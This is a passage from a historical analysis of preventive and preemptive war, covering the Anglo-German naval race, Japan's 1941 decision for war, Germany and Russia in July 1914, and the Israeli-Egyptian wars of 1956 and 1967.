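The fear had some basis. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain should "Copenhagen" the German fleet, and the king reportedly told him he must be mad. But no British government adopted the idea. 1914-1918-online explains that until well after 1906, British naval planning had more to do with France, Russia and the cost of defending an empire than with Germany.

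When Britain did become alarmed, it built more ships. In 1909 the Admiralty persuaded the cabinet that Germany was secretly speeding up its programme, and after months of argument the government agreed to a large shipbuilding budget. The Admiralty had overestimated how many dreadnoughts Germany would soon have. If Britain had relied on a preventive attack to keep its lead, the same error could have started a war instead of mainly costing money.

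By mid-1913 the naval race was effectively over. According to Echevarria, Germany had put 17 dreadnoughts into service and Britain 29. Britain also had nearly twice as many older battleships. Echevarria argues more generally that the arms race before 1914 was more an effect than a cause, because governments deliberately used armaments to deter or intimidate their rivals. The naval race fits this argument well, since the dreadnought made it possible for Germany to catch up, but Germany had started trying under Tirpitz's policy eight years before the ship existed.

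The new ships also gave Germany a reason to delay war. They were too large for the Kiel Canal between the Baltic and the North Sea, and Germany did not finish widening it until the summer of 1914. According to the historian Michael Clemmesen, Fisher and the commander of the Danish navy expected Germany to be more willing to risk war once the work was finished.

### Japan and the American fleet in 1941

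In July 1940 the US Congress voted to expand the navy by about 70 per cent. The expansion threatened a ratio that Japanese naval planners had treated as essential for decades. A review published by The Japan Society traces the ratio to Japan's 1907 defence plan, which called for a fleet 70 per cent as strong as the American one. Some Japanese strategists believed that a fleet crossing the ocean to attack needed to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defender. At a ratio of 10 to 7, the American fleet would be only 43 per cent stronger.

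The navy's projections appear in *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, a chapter of a study that former Japanese officers prepared for the US Army after the war. The chapter has no fleet ratio for 1942, but later histories put the Japanese projection at 65 per cent.

| Year | Japanese fleet as a share of the US fleet | Expected aircraft output, Japanese navy | Expected aircraft output, United States |
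|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | About 70% | – | – |
| 1942 | 65% | 4,000 | 47,900 |
| 1943 | About 50% | 8,000 | 85,000 |
| 1944 | 30% or less | 12,000 | More than 100,000 |

The ratios for 1943 and 1944 were the most optimistic that the planners could justify. They put the 1941 ratio slightly higher, at 75 per cent, when they counted only ships fit for action. The aircraft figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the American totals include army planes. The Japanese army expected to build about as many planes as the navy, but few of its planes could fight at sea.

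Former officers writing after a defeat may have exaggerated their foresight, but speeches from 1941 show the same reasoning. On 4 November Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the Navy General Staff, said that Japan had a good chance in the opening battles if war began in early December, but that it was hard to tell whether Japan could win several years into the war. The next day General Hajime Sugiyama, the army chief of staff, told the emperor's conference that each day of delay would put Japan at a greater disadvantage. He argued that Japan could not keep up with American aircraft production and that American defences in the Philippines were improving quickly. By the spring, better weather would make fighting possible in the north, and Japan might have to face the Soviet Union as well. The conference set a deadline of midnight on 30 November for diplomacy.

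The loss of oil imports also helps explain this haste. On 26 July 1941, a year after the American naval programme began, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in response to Japan's occupation of southern Indochina. Japan could no longer buy American oil, and the British and Dutch supported the measure. Morton's *Japan's Decision for War* recounts a warning from the head of Japan's Planning Board that the blockade would bring collapse within two years. Nagano told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for only a year and a half of war. He doubted that Japan could win in that time, and at that point advised leaving the alliance with Germany and Italy and reaching an agreement with the United States.

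Japan had two reasons to expect its position to worsen. The American fleet would overwhelm it by 1944, and its own ships might run out of fuel even sooner. The United States demanded that Japan withdraw from China, but the Japanese army refused. Japanese leaders chose instead to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, and concluded that this would mean war with the United States.

That conclusion was more doubtful than the naval forecasts. Roosevelt might have struggled to persuade Congress to declare war if Japan had attacked only British and Dutch colonies. Japanese leaders also had no convincing plan for winning a long war, and mostly hoped that heavy losses would persuade the Americans to settle. They were right that their relative strength would fall, and during the war the United States built 8,812 naval vessels while Japan built 589. But this did not mean that war was inevitable or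 that Japan could win it.

### Why Britain did not attack

Britain could respond to Germany's naval programme without fighting, but Japan largely lacked that option with its rivals. British shipyards were the largest in the world, and German ships took years to build, so Britain could answer each new German programme with one of its own. An alliance with Japan in 1902 and an agreement with Russia in 1907 also let Britain concentrate more ships near home. In 1904 Japan had no comparable way to offset the Russian army that the Trans-Siberian Railway would bring. In 1941 the Japanese navy thought that Japan could build at most 300,000 tons of warships a year and that the United States could build well over three times as much.

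Britain also had less to gain from an attack than Japan did. Sinking the German fleet in harbour would have gained Britain a few years, but Germany would still have had its industry and the strongest army in Europe. Japan hoped to do more than delay its rivals. In 1904 it hoped to secure Korea and drive Russia from Port Arthur, and in 1941 to take the oil it could no longer buy. In both cases Japan was already in a serious territorial dispute with its rival, whereas Britain and Germany had no such dispute.

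These differences all predict the same outcomes, so three cases are not enough to show which mattered most. Britain also never had to decide whether to remain restrained if it could no longer stay ahead, because Germany shifted money from battleships to its army after 1912.

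## Germany, Russia and the outbreak of war in 1914

Germany gave its army priority because it expected to fight France and Russia at the same time, and Russia was growing stronger. Defeat by Japan and the revolution of 1905 had left Russia unable to fight a major European war, but its army recovered within a few years. In 1913 Tsar Nicholas II approved an army expansion called the Great Programme, and the Russian parliament passed it in the summer of 1914. The programme would enlarge the peacetime army by about 40 per cent, or nearly half a million men. France, Russia's ally, was also lending money for strategic railways in Russian Poland, which bordered both Germany and Austria-Hungary. Russia planned to complete the expansion and the railways by 1917.

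### Why 1917 mattered to the German army

Germany's plan for a two-front war would work only if Russia was slow to mobilise. General Alfred von Schlieffen, then chief of the General Staff, wrote it in December 1905, when Russia was at its weakest. As Oliver Stein describes it in 1914-1918-Online, German armies would go around the French border fortresses through Belgium and the Netherlands, and destroy the French army southwest of Paris about forty days after mobilisation. The troops would then travel east to face Russia, but Schlieffen never worked out in detail what they would do there.

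His successor was General Helmuth von Moltke, nephew of the Moltke who had wanted to attack France in 1875. The younger Moltke kept the basic plan but left out the Netherlands, so that Germany could trade through a neutral neighbour during a British blockade. This left a narrower route through Belgium, and Germany would have to seize the fortress of Liège in the first days of a war.

From about 1910, German intelligence saw that Russia was learning to mobilise faster. Russia hoped that by 1917 it could have most of its army in place about 18 days after mobilisation. If France held out for forty days, the Russians would have about three weeks to attack while most of the German army was still in the west. The German General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest, Germany would have little prospect of victory.

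The political scientist Dong Sun Lee traces how Germany's war plan shaped both its motivation for preventive war against Russia and the room for diplomacy. An army that planned to defend would also have faced more Russians in 1917, but their arriving three weeks sooner would not have ruined its whole strategy. In 1913 Moltke also dropped the plan for sending the main army east, and after that Germany could not fight Russia without attacking France first.

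Germany could also respond to its decline by enlarging its army, but for a long time it made little effort to do so. In the 1890s its population was 50 percent larger than France's, but its standing army was smaller. The War Ministry feared that rapid growth would lower the quality of the troops, and after 1898 much of the money went to the navy. Two army laws in 1912 and 1913 added 166,000 soldiers. Echevarria argues that Germany passed them at least as much because of its diplomatic defeats between 1905 and 1911 as because of Russia's recovery.

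The new laws solved the problem only briefly. France extended military service from two years to three in 1913, and Russia went ahead with its own expansion. By the summer of 1914 Germany had carried out most of its increase, while Russia's had barely begun. German generals saw an opportunity that would disappear within about three years.

### The War Council and the spring of 1914

On Sunday 8 December 1912, during the First Balkan War, Kaiser Wilhelm II summoned Moltke and three admirals to his palace in Berlin. The German ambassador in London had just reported a warning that Britain would help France if Germany attacked it. Müller, one of the admirals, described the meeting in a diary entry that historians have argued about ever since. *The “War Council” (December 1912)* records the Kaiser as saying that Austria-Hungary must deal firmly with the Serbs, and that Germany could not avoid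 war if Russia supported them. Moltke considered war inevitable, "the sooner, the better". Admiral Tirpitz wanted to delay it by a year and a half. Moltke answered that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany's opponents could afford to arm faster.

Moltke was clearly arguing for preventive war. Fritz Fischer went further and saw the meeting as a decision to start a war once Tirpitz's eighteen-month delay had passed. Counted from December 1912, that delay ended in June 1914, when the widened Kiel Canal opened. John Röhl dedicated his essay on the meeting, *Dress rehearsal in December*, to Fischer.

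The diary gives little support to the idea of a timetable. Müller concluded that the meeting had produced "almost no results". He noted that Moltke wanted war soon but had not proposed an ultimatum that would make Russia or France start one. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not attend, and Müller wrote to him that afternoon only about influencing the press. During the Balkan wars, Bethmann urged Austria-Hungary to be moderate. Moltke also advised caution in February 1913, when he told Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austrian chief of staff, that the attack would have to come from the Slavs.

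By the spring of 1914 Moltke was more insistent. According to Conrad's memoirs, Moltke told him on 12 May that any delay would reduce their chances, because Germany could not compete with Russia in numbers. Soon afterwards Moltke spoke to Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, on a drive from Potsdam to Berlin. Jagow later recalled Moltke saying that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that he did not know how Germany could cope after that. In Jagow's account, Moltke urged the government to bring about a preventive war while the army could still win it, but Jagow refused.

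Bethmann also feared Russia, but he was much less sure about war. He reportedly wondered whether it was worth planting trees on his estate near Berlin, since the Russians would be there in a few years. Yet in early June he told the Bavarian envoy that the Kaiser had never fought a preventive war and would not fight one. He thought a world war would topple thrones and strengthen the socialists. These remarks make it hard to believe that the government had already decided on war when Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, was shot at Sarajevo on 28 June. But they show why it might take greater risks in a crisis than ten years earlier.

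### Support for Austria-Hungary

Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia. Germany at first reacted cautiously. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 2012) describes how the German ambassador in Vienna warned against hasty steps until the Kaiser reprimanded him and demanded a reckoning with Serbia "now or never".

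On 5 July an Austrian envoy, Count Hoyos, brought a request for German support. The Kaiser promised it, even if it led to war with Russia, and Bethmann confirmed the promise the next day. This promise is usually called the "blank cheque". According to the Austrian ambassador's report, the Kaiser said that Russia was not at all ready for war and would think hard before fighting, and that Austria-Hungary would regret missing such a favourable moment.

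The Kaiser then left for his summer cruise, and Moltke stayed at a spa until 25 July. They could be away so soon before starting a European war because the army had its plans ready and needed little preparation. Moltke's deputy wrote to Jagow on 17 July that the General Staff was prepared and for the moment had nothing to do.

German leaders hoped that Austria-Hungary would defeat Serbia quickly and that Russia would stand aside. That would strengthen Germany's one dependable ally, and it might break up the Entente, the grouping of Russia, France and Britain, if France refused to support Russia. If Russia did fight, German leaders preferred that it fight in 1914 rather than in 1917. On 18 July, Jagow wrote to the ambassador in London that Russia was not ready, but that in a few years it would crush Germany with its numbers, its Baltic fleet and its railways. He wrote that he did not want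 a preventive war, but that Germany should not shrink from war if it came.

The diary of Kurt Riezler, Bethmann's assistant, shows that the chancellor had similar thoughts in early July. He described Russia as growing and growing, and weighing on Germany like a nightmare. Historians use these entries cautiously, because they survive on loose sheets and Riezler may have rewritten them later. Jarausch, who relied on the diary, calls the policy a "calculated risk". Bethmann was willing to support a local war and accept the danger of a continental one.

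The crisis therefore became a test of Russian intentions. If Russia went to war over Serbia while it was still unready, German leaders would conclude that it had meant to fight them sooner or later. If it gave way, they would have more reason to hope for peace and would face a weaker Entente. But Russia might defend Serbia whether it planned to attack Germany in 1917 or only wanted to stop Austria-Hungary from crushing a friendly state, and German leaders would take either response as proof that it planned to attack.

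### Was it a preventive war?

In February 1918 Bethmann told a liberal politician, "Lord yes, in a certain sense it was a preventive war", and recalled the generals saying that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time. In 1919, however, he denied that Germany had encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia. Because he made both remarks after the war had begun, and the second while defending his reputation, historians have looked mostly at what German leaders wanted in July 1914.

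Fischer reopened the question in *Germany's Aims in the First World War*, first published in German in 1961. He argued that Germany deliberately provoked the war to become a world power, partly to escape unrest at home, and that it wanted to fight before Russia had rearmed. He defined preventive war too narrowly to call this war preventive, but his account includes the preventive motive. Annika Mombauer's *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War* (2001) puts more weight on the generals, who wanted war in 1914 and pressed civilian leaders to accept it.

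Dale Copeland makes the strongest claim. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a forum on the origins of the war, he argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a localised punishment of Serbia because this might be its last good chance to beat Russia. On his reading, German diplomacy in late July mostly aimed to make Russia look guilty and keep Britain neutral.

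John Vasquez doubts that the Kaiser and Bethmann shared the generals' view. In *Was the First World War a Preventive War?* (2014), he argues that preventive thinking among soldiers does not show that the decision-makers went to war for that reason. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), and Thomas Otte, in *July Crisis* (2014), also stress the hope that the war would stay in the Balkans. Clark spreads responsibility among several governments, while Otte is harsher on Vienna and Berlin. 1914-1918-Online's *July Crisis 1914* (2018) reports that most of the recent work likewise examines decisions in all the great-power capitals.

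Levy takes a position between these views. In *Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914* (1990), he argues that German leaders most wanted a local war, followed by a continental war, a negotiated settlement, and lastly a world war that included Britain. If this is right, the preventive motivation explains why Germany would risk a continental war that was not its first choice. An MIT course handout gives a similar ranking for the German elite as a whole, but says that the army actively wanted a continental war, while Bethmann and the Kaiser would rather have returned to the situation before the crisis.

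The Kaiser's behaviour on 28 July is good evidence for that division. When he read Serbia's reply to the Austrian ultimatum, which accepted most of the demands, he wrote in the margin that every reason for war had disappeared. He proposed that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade as a pledge and then negotiate. Copeland can explain a public gesture as an attempt to shift the blame to Russia, but this note was private. Copeland's ranking fits Moltke well, but it does not fit the Kaiser, and it is unclear whether it fits Bethmann. Bethmann passed on the Kaiser's proposal late and in a weaker form, and told the ambassador in Vienna not to give the impression that Germany was holding Austria-Hungary back. He might have done this because he wanted a continental war, or because he still wanted Austria-Hungary to have its local one.

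Marc Trachtenberg agrees that Germany fought a preventive war but denies that this makes it mainly responsible. He finds similar thinking among Russian and French leaders, and argues that Fischer played down how much Germany was reacting to Russian moves. Copeland replies that the resemblance is superficial. He argues that France and Russia prepared to fight because they expected war within days, while Germany feared a decline that lay years ahead. In this report's terms, the French and Russian motive was closer to preemption. Stephen Schuker adds that in France and Russia preventive thinking was largely confined to soldiers, who had little political power there.

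Schuker also doubts that the German fear counts as a preventive motive, because German leaders had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile. Levy's answer to Fischer, that the attacker's belief is what matters, applies here too, but Schuker's point is still a strong criticism of Germany's judgement. Robert Jervis, who introduced the forum, thinks Germany had some reason to worry about a rearmed Russia, even if better policies might have dealt with the danger. German leaders could forecast Russia's strength in 1917 fairly well, but the case for war depended on what Russia would do with that strength, and they had much less evidence about that.

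### Why Russia did not wait

A rising state normally gains from delay, and Russia in 1914 had an unusually clear reason to avoid war for three years. In *Shifting Power, Preventive Logic, and the Response of the Target* (2017), Levy and the historian William Mulligan examine why it did not. They point out that research on preventive war has concentrated on the declining state rather than its target. A target can hide its growing strength, accommodate its rival until the danger has passed, arm faster, try to deter an attack, or strike first.

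Several of these options were of little use to Russia in July 1914. It could not hide an army expansion that needed a vote in parliament, or railways that needed French loans. It was already arming, but the results would come too late. It had little hope of winning by striking first, because Germany mobilised faster. That left accommodation, which meant letting Austria-Hungary punish Serbia, or deterrence.

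The military balance gave Russia reason to accommodate Germany. General Vladimir Sukhomlinov, the war minister, privately warned that Russia would remain inferior until 1917 or 1918. But when a German newspaper claimed in March 1914 that Russia would be ready to attack in about three years, he inspired an article in a St Petersburg paper announcing that Russia wanted peace but was ready for war. Another article in June declared that Russia was ready and that France must be ready too. The articles were meant to discourage a German attack, but the second gave the Kaiser another reason to expect a Russian attack. He wrote on a report of it that any German who still doubted that Russia and France were working for an early war belonged in a madhouse.

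Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia on 23 July, and the Russian ministers met the next day. Alexander Krivoshein, the influential agriculture minister, accepted that rearmament was unfinished. But he argued that Russia's earlier caution had failed to satisfy Germany and Austria-Hungary, and that a firm stand now offered the best chance of peace. Sukhomlinov did not press his private doubts. The ministers agreed to prepare a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary.

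Krivoshein based his argument on recent experience. In 1909 a German threat had forced Russia to accept Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia, and in 1912 Russia had declined to fight for Serbia's claim to a port on the Adriatic. Russian leaders thought that another retreat would invite further demands and make their promises worthless in the Balkans. They also had to consider France, whose president had just visited St Petersburg and reaffirmed the alliance. If Russia gave way again, it might not get French help when it needed it later. Russian newspapers and members of parliament wanted the government to stand firm too.

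Serbia also added to Russia's power. In a war it would tie down a large part of the Austrian army, and a Balkans dominated by Austria-Hungary would threaten Russia's position near the Turkish Straits, through which much of its grain trade passed. Giving up Serbia would therefore have weakened Russia in later disputes, much as Finland feared in 1939 that ceding a few islands would weaken it. By waiting, Russia would gain soldiers and railways but might lose an ally and some of its influence.

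Russia might still have prevented a war in 1914 by abandoning Serbia, since Bethmann and the Kaiser hoped for a local victory. But Moltke feared the larger army Russia would have in 1917, and abandoning Serbia would not have changed that. Russia could not commit itself in 1914 to not using that army. It might have offered to slow the Great Programme, but then it would have remained weaker than Germany, which had just expanded its own forces.

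In *Better Now Than Later* (2014), Jack Snyder argues that every continental great power, not just Germany, saw 1914 as a relatively good year for a war. France could be more confident that Russia would fight if the war began in the Balkans, where Russian interests were at stake, and Russia could count on France, which had recently enlarged its army. Each government could also find some reason to fear that conditions would be worse later. In an exchange with Snyder the following year, Levy replied that this exaggerates how attractive war looked outside Germany. Russian leaders would have preferred to avoid war in 1914, and they knew that their army was about to become much stronger.

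Levy's reply is more convincing for Russia than for France. Sukhomlinov's private warnings are hard to reconcile with a belief that 1914 was a favourable year. But Russian ministers did think they had a strong ally and a tolerable chance if war had to come, and this probably made them more willing to risk it. They could think this without believing that 1914 was a better time for war than 1917.

### Belief in the offensive

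Hours mattered in July 1914 because armies needed days to call up reservists and move them to the frontier by train, and because the general staffs, who had faith in quick offensives, thought those days would be decisive. Germany's fear of Russia's strength by 1917 could not by itself have created this urgency.

*The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (Van Evera, 1984) collects arguments behind this faith in the offensive, some of them remarkably weak. The French general Ferdinand Foch argued that better firearms favoured the attack. If 2,000 men attacked 1,000 and everyone fired once a minute, the attackers would have an advantage of 1,000 bullets a minute. If everyone fired ten times a minute, the advantage would grow to 10,000. But the ratio is two to one in both cases, and Foch ignored that the attackers would be crossing open ground while the defenders lay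 in trenches.

According to Stein, Moltke doubted that the war would be short, and two leading German theorists expected a long one. They still agreed on the need for a powerful offensive, because they thought a long war would be ruinous and that only an attack might prevent it. Many German generals saw the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 as support for this view, since the Japanese had attacked at terrible cost and won.

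If attack is easy, a small lead in assembling troops can decide who takes territory. Van Evera therefore counts mobilising first as preemption, even if the state does not fire first. The temptation to mobilise first depends on how secretly a state can do it, how much it changes the ratio of forces, and how much land the new ratio would let the state take or hold. Russia's early preparations made Germany worry about secret mobilisation. Moltke complained in a memorandum to Bethmann (*The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*) that Russia kept saying it had not mobilised, while preparing so thoroughly that it could advance within days of announcing mobilisation.

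### From 24 July to 4 August

Austria-Hungary timed its ultimatum to reach Serbia after the French president had left Russia. Manfried Rauchensteiner's *The First World War* recounts that Berlin saw the final text on 22 July, approved of it, and asked Vienna to delay delivery by about an hour because the French were leaving later than expected. Serbia had 48 hours to answer. Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, immediately thought war was unavoidable.

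On 25 July Serbia accepted most but not all of the demands, and Austria-Hungary broke off relations. Russia decided that day to begin pre-mobilisation measures, and started them on 26 July. LibreTexts' *The July Crisis* notes that Russian leaders insisted these steps did not make war inevitable and continued to support British attempts at mediation. Russia could reasonably distinguish mobilisation from war, since its army could mobilise and then wait behind the frontier. The German army could not wait, because its plan required troops to enter Belgium almost immediately.

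Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, although its army would not be ready to invade for about two weeks. According to *The First World War*, Count Berchtold, the foreign minister, wanted to create a fait accompli before anyone could mediate. The declaration came on the same day as the Kaiser's proposal to stop at Belgrade and left much less time to pursue that proposal.

On 29 July, the day Austrian guns shelled Belgrade, Moltke sent Bethmann a memorandum describing how a general war could start without anyone wanting it. If Austria-Hungary invaded Serbia, it would have to mobilise the rest of its army to protect itself from Russia. This would lead to a clash with Russia, and Germany would have to mobilise to support its ally. Russia would then call up its remaining forces and claim French help. Moltke expected the war to destroy European civilisation for decades. But where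 in May he had worried about the next two or three years, he now also warned that Germany's military position was becoming less favourable "by the day", because its neighbours were preparing while it was not.

The Tsar approved a general mobilisation that day, then cancelled it in the evening after a telegram from the Kaiser and ordered a partial one against Austria-Hungary alone. His generals protested because they had no workable plan for a partial mobilisation, and attempting one would disrupt the railways and delay the full mobilisation they would need against Germany. A partial mobilisation might have reassured Germany, but it would have left Russia more exposed to a German attack.

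Late on 29 July Bethmann learned that Britain was unlikely to stay neutral if Germany fought France. During the night he sent Vienna much sharper messages, urging it to accept mediation on the basis that its army would halt in Belgrade. Levy's ranking explains this change well, since Bethmann now faced the outcome he least wanted, a world war. But Moltke was urging Conrad at the same time to mobilise against Russia, and the conflicting messages led Berchtold to ask who was in charge in Berlin.

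On the afternoon of 30 July Sazonov persuaded the Tsar to restore the general mobilisation. That evening, before Berlin had confirmed the news, Moltke and the war minister got Bethmann to agree to decide by noon the next day whether to proclaim a "state of imminent danger of war", the last step before German mobilisation. The MIT handout treats this as the confrontation in which the army prevailed. Confirmation from Russia arrived shortly before the deadline. Germany might have mobilised without it, but the news let Bethmann present the war as a defence against Russia, which he thought essential for winning over German socialists. Admiral Müller wrote in his diary on 1 August that the government had done very well in making Germany appear to be the one attacked.

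At midnight on 31 July Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop all its military measures. The French commander, General Joseph Joffre, had warned that day that France would lose 15 to 20 kilometres of territory for every 24 hours it delayed calling up reservists. Yet political reasons could outweigh the supposed advantage of moving first. France kept its troops ten kilometres behind the border to avoid an accidental clash and to show Britain that it was not the aggressor, as Achieving the Dream recounts.

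Germany ordered mobilisation on 1 August, within about an hour of France, and declared war on Russia the same day. That evening a misleading report from London suggested that Britain might keep France neutral. The Kaiser told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that this was impossible, because the army had only its western plan and would arrive in the east as a disorganised crowd. Germany occupied Luxembourg and sent Belgium an ultimatum on 2 August, declared war on France on 3 August and invaded Belgium on 4 August, the third day of mobilisation. Britain declared war that night.

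The historian A. J. P. Taylor called the First World War a "war by timetable". Trachtenberg doubts this, because leaders understood that mobilisation was dangerous and used the danger to put pressure on one another. In his view, the threat of war largely gave each side its reason to compromise. But Jervis and colleagues record Trachtenberg's surprise at how little attention the continental governments gave to the terms of a settlement. Russia and France produced no serious plan to punish Serbia while leaving it independent, and Germany showed little interest in a political solution until the last days before the war.

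When Bethmann finally pressed for a settlement, the mobilisation timetables left him about a day and a half before Germany's own deadline expired. But they had not forced Germany to support Austria-Hungary on 5 July, or Austria-Hungary to declare war on 28 July. The political scientist Dan Reiter counts the First World War as one of only three preemptive wars since 1816, but the German generals had accepted the case for fighting long before anyone mobilised.

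Russia mobilised faster than the German plan had assumed, even without the new railways. Its troops invaded East Prussia in force on 17 August, and Moltke sent two corps from the western front to meet them. The corps arrived too late for the German victory at Tannenberg and missed the Battle of the Marne, where the French and British stopped the German advance in early September, about forty days after mobilisation.

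## Egypt, Israel and the war of June 1967

Israel attacked Egypt in October 1956 and again in June 1967. Reiter counts the 1967 attack as one of three preemptive wars, and many textbooks also call it preemptive. The 1956 attack fits the definition of a preventive war much better, and it led to the arrangements in Sinai that collapsed in 1967.

### The Sinai campaign of 1956

In September 1955 Egypt announced that it would buy Soviet-made tanks, bombers and jet fighters through Czechoslovakia. Israeli leaders could estimate roughly when the balance would shift, because Egypt needed time to receive the weapons and train crews. They expected to face a later war on much worse terms, but thought they could win if they fought soon. Levy expects the preventive motivation to be strongest under these conditions. *Democracy and Preventive War* (Levy and Gochal 2001) uses the 1956 Sinai campaign to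 examine whether democracies fight preventive wars.

Israel still waited a year. In late 1955 its cabinet rejected a plan to seize the Straits of Tiran, the narrow passage to the Israeli port of Eilat, which Egypt had closed to Israeli shipping. In July 1956 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal. Britain and France wanted it back and secretly agreed with Israel on a joint campaign. Israel attacked in Sinai on 29 October, the British and French air forces joined in two days later, and their troops landed at the canal on 5 November (Golani, 2010, *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7*). By then France had also sent Israel tanks and jets, which narrowed the gap that had caused alarm in 1955. The Czech weapons therefore explain Israel's wish for a war better than its timing.

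*The domestic sources of Israel's decision to launch the 1956 Sinai campaign* (2015) gives domestic causes as much weight as foreign ones. It argues that the severe economic crisis caused by mass immigration between 1948 and 1951 led Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion, ruling party bosses and the army to form a coalition for war, each for their own reasons. The historian Benny Morris sees the war as a continuation of years of border clashes. But the clashes and the economic crisis were several years old when Israel began preparing for full-scale war, while the arms deal was a few weeks old. This timing makes the preventive explanation the most convincing of the three, although Israel also needed allies before it would act.

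Israel withdrew from Sinai in 1957 under American pressure. A United Nations force took up positions on the Egyptian side of the border, and ships could reach Eilat. The Soviet Union soon replaced the equipment that Egypt had lost, so the advantage Israel gained from the war lasted only a few years.

### From the Soviet warning to the Israeli attack

Early in 1967 neither Nasser nor the Israeli prime minister, Levi Eshkol, was looking for a war. Part of the Egyptian army was fighting in Yemen. Israel's worst relations were with Syria, and on 7 April Israeli fighters shot down six Syrian aircraft without losing any of their own. Israeli officials also publicly threatened to bring down the Syrian government.

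On 13 May the Soviet Union warned Egypt that Israel was massing about 11 brigades to attack Syria. Elbahtimy, in *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War*, traces the warning through at least three channels, including a conversation in Moscow with Anwar Sadat, the speaker of the Egyptian parliament. The warning was false, but Egypt began moving troops into Sinai the next day and had 50,000 to 80,000 there within a week. On 16 May it asked the UN troops to leave the border, and on 18 May Nasser ordered them out altogether. On 22 May he closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and any others carrying strategic goods to Israel. Israel had long said it would treat such a closure as a cause for war.

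Israel had ordered full mobilisation on 19 May, but on 23 May the cabinet put off military action and sent the foreign minister, Abba Eban, to Paris, London and Washington. President Lyndon Johnson proposed that maritime nations declare a right of passage through the straits and, if Egypt refused, send a convoy with naval protection. The UN secretary-general suggested a freeze of two or three weeks, in which Egypt would not enforce the blockade and Israel would not test it. Egypt's vice president was due in Washington on 7 June.

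Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt on 30 May that would put the Jordanian army under Egyptian command if war began. Iraq joined a few days later. On 1 June Eshkol gave the defence ministry to Moshe Dayan, who favoured an early attack. On 3 June Dayan told reporters that it was too late for a spontaneous military response and too early to judge what diplomacy would achieve. He later wrote that he had hoped to suggest that Israel was not about to fight. The government decided on 4 June to go to war.

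On the morning of 5 June the Israeli air force attacked Egypt's airfields, and later those of Jordan and Syria. *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"* (Kurtulus, 2007) reports that Egypt lost 304 of its 419 warplanes, Jordan its whole air force and Syria half of its own, nearly all on the ground. Israel captured Sinai, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank and the Golan Heights in six days.

### Egypt's fear of the reactor at Dimona

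Egypt had its own reason to think that time favoured its enemy, because Israel was working towards a nuclear weapon at Dimona, in the Negev desert. In February 1966 Nasser threatened a "preventive" war if Israel began to develop nuclear weapons, according to JTA's *Johnson Sees Egyptians Reported Discussing Israel Nuclear Efforts*. JTA's *Nasser Indicates Egypt Is Working on Nuclear Weapons Blames Israel* reported that he also told the BBC he was "seriously afraid" that the Arabs would have to fight such a war if Israel got the bomb.

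The threat was hard to take at face value. Time's *Egypt Back to the Balcony* reported it alongside Nasser's vow to keep 70,000 soldiers in Yemen, for five years if necessary. Israeli intelligence officers did not think a full-scale war over Dimona was practical for him, but they took the possibility of an air raid seriously. Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli chief of staff, worried that the reactor lacked international legitimacy. He said in 1965 that if Egypt bombed it and Israel wanted to go to war in response, the whole world might give Israel an ultimatum. Late in 1966 he cited the danger to Dimona in arguing for restraint against Syria.

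Cohen argues in *Crossing the Threshold* (2007) that Israel could have tested a nuclear device in the second half of 1966. Eshkol refused a test, partly because it might provoke Egypt into war. In February 1967 American officials saw reports that Israel might be able to assemble a weapon in six to eight weeks, but they had reservations about them, according to copies of their papers in the Jewish Virtual Library.

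A deal might have reduced Egypt's fear. Meir Amit, the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had opened a secret channel to Cairo and saw the years from 1966 to 1968 as perhaps the last chance to discuss the nuclear question with Egypt. He was invited to Cairo, possibly to meet Nasser, but Eshkol's government thought the visit too risky. In April 1967 an Israeli scientist privately offered the Americans ideas for keeping nuclear weapons out of the region. Cohen takes these as signs that Eshkol would have accepted a political solution, but the scientist's proposals remain unknown. Egypt would also have found it hard to verify any promise to stop the nuclear programme, because Israel had kept it secret.

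Elbahtimy (2018), in *Missing the mark*, finds that fear of Israel's Dimona reactor played only a marginal role in the crisis. He draws mainly on Arabic sources, including first-hand accounts of Egyptian decisions, and blames miscalculation for Egypt's slide into war. Egypt planned an attack on Dimona but never carried it out. Nasser's public moves in May also fit an effort to protect Syria and recover what Egypt had lost in 1956 better than a campaign against the reactor, since bombing it would hardly have required 80,000 soldiers.

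### Israel's alarm over Dimona

Dimona mattered more to the Israelis. Avner Cohen argues in *The 1967 Six-Day War* (Wilson Center, 2017), his fullest reconstruction of the crisis, that Israel's reaction to the Egyptian build-up cannot be explained without its fear for the reactor. On 16 May, after reports that Egypt had moved bombers to Sinai, Rabin warned that Dimona might be their target. The next day two Egyptian MiG-21 fighters flew over it, too high and fast for Israeli jets to intercept. That night Eshkol and Rabin called up another armoured brigade and strengthened the site's defences. By 19 May the air force had permission to hit every Egyptian airfield in Sinai at once if Egypt attacked the reactor.

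This part of the account is well documented because it comes largely from histories based on Israeli military archives. The minutes of a ministerial meeting also record Rabin's report of a second flight on 26 May, in which four MiGs entered Israeli airspace and two headed for Dimona. The minutes record that Eshkol then left to talk privately with Rabin and General Ezer Weizman, but not what they discussed. The Wilson Center's *Document Notes* relies on two Israeli historians for the content of that talk. According to them, Israel had intercepted a message about coordination between fighters and bombers, and Weizman thought that at least 40 aircraft might attack Dimona, perhaps that night.

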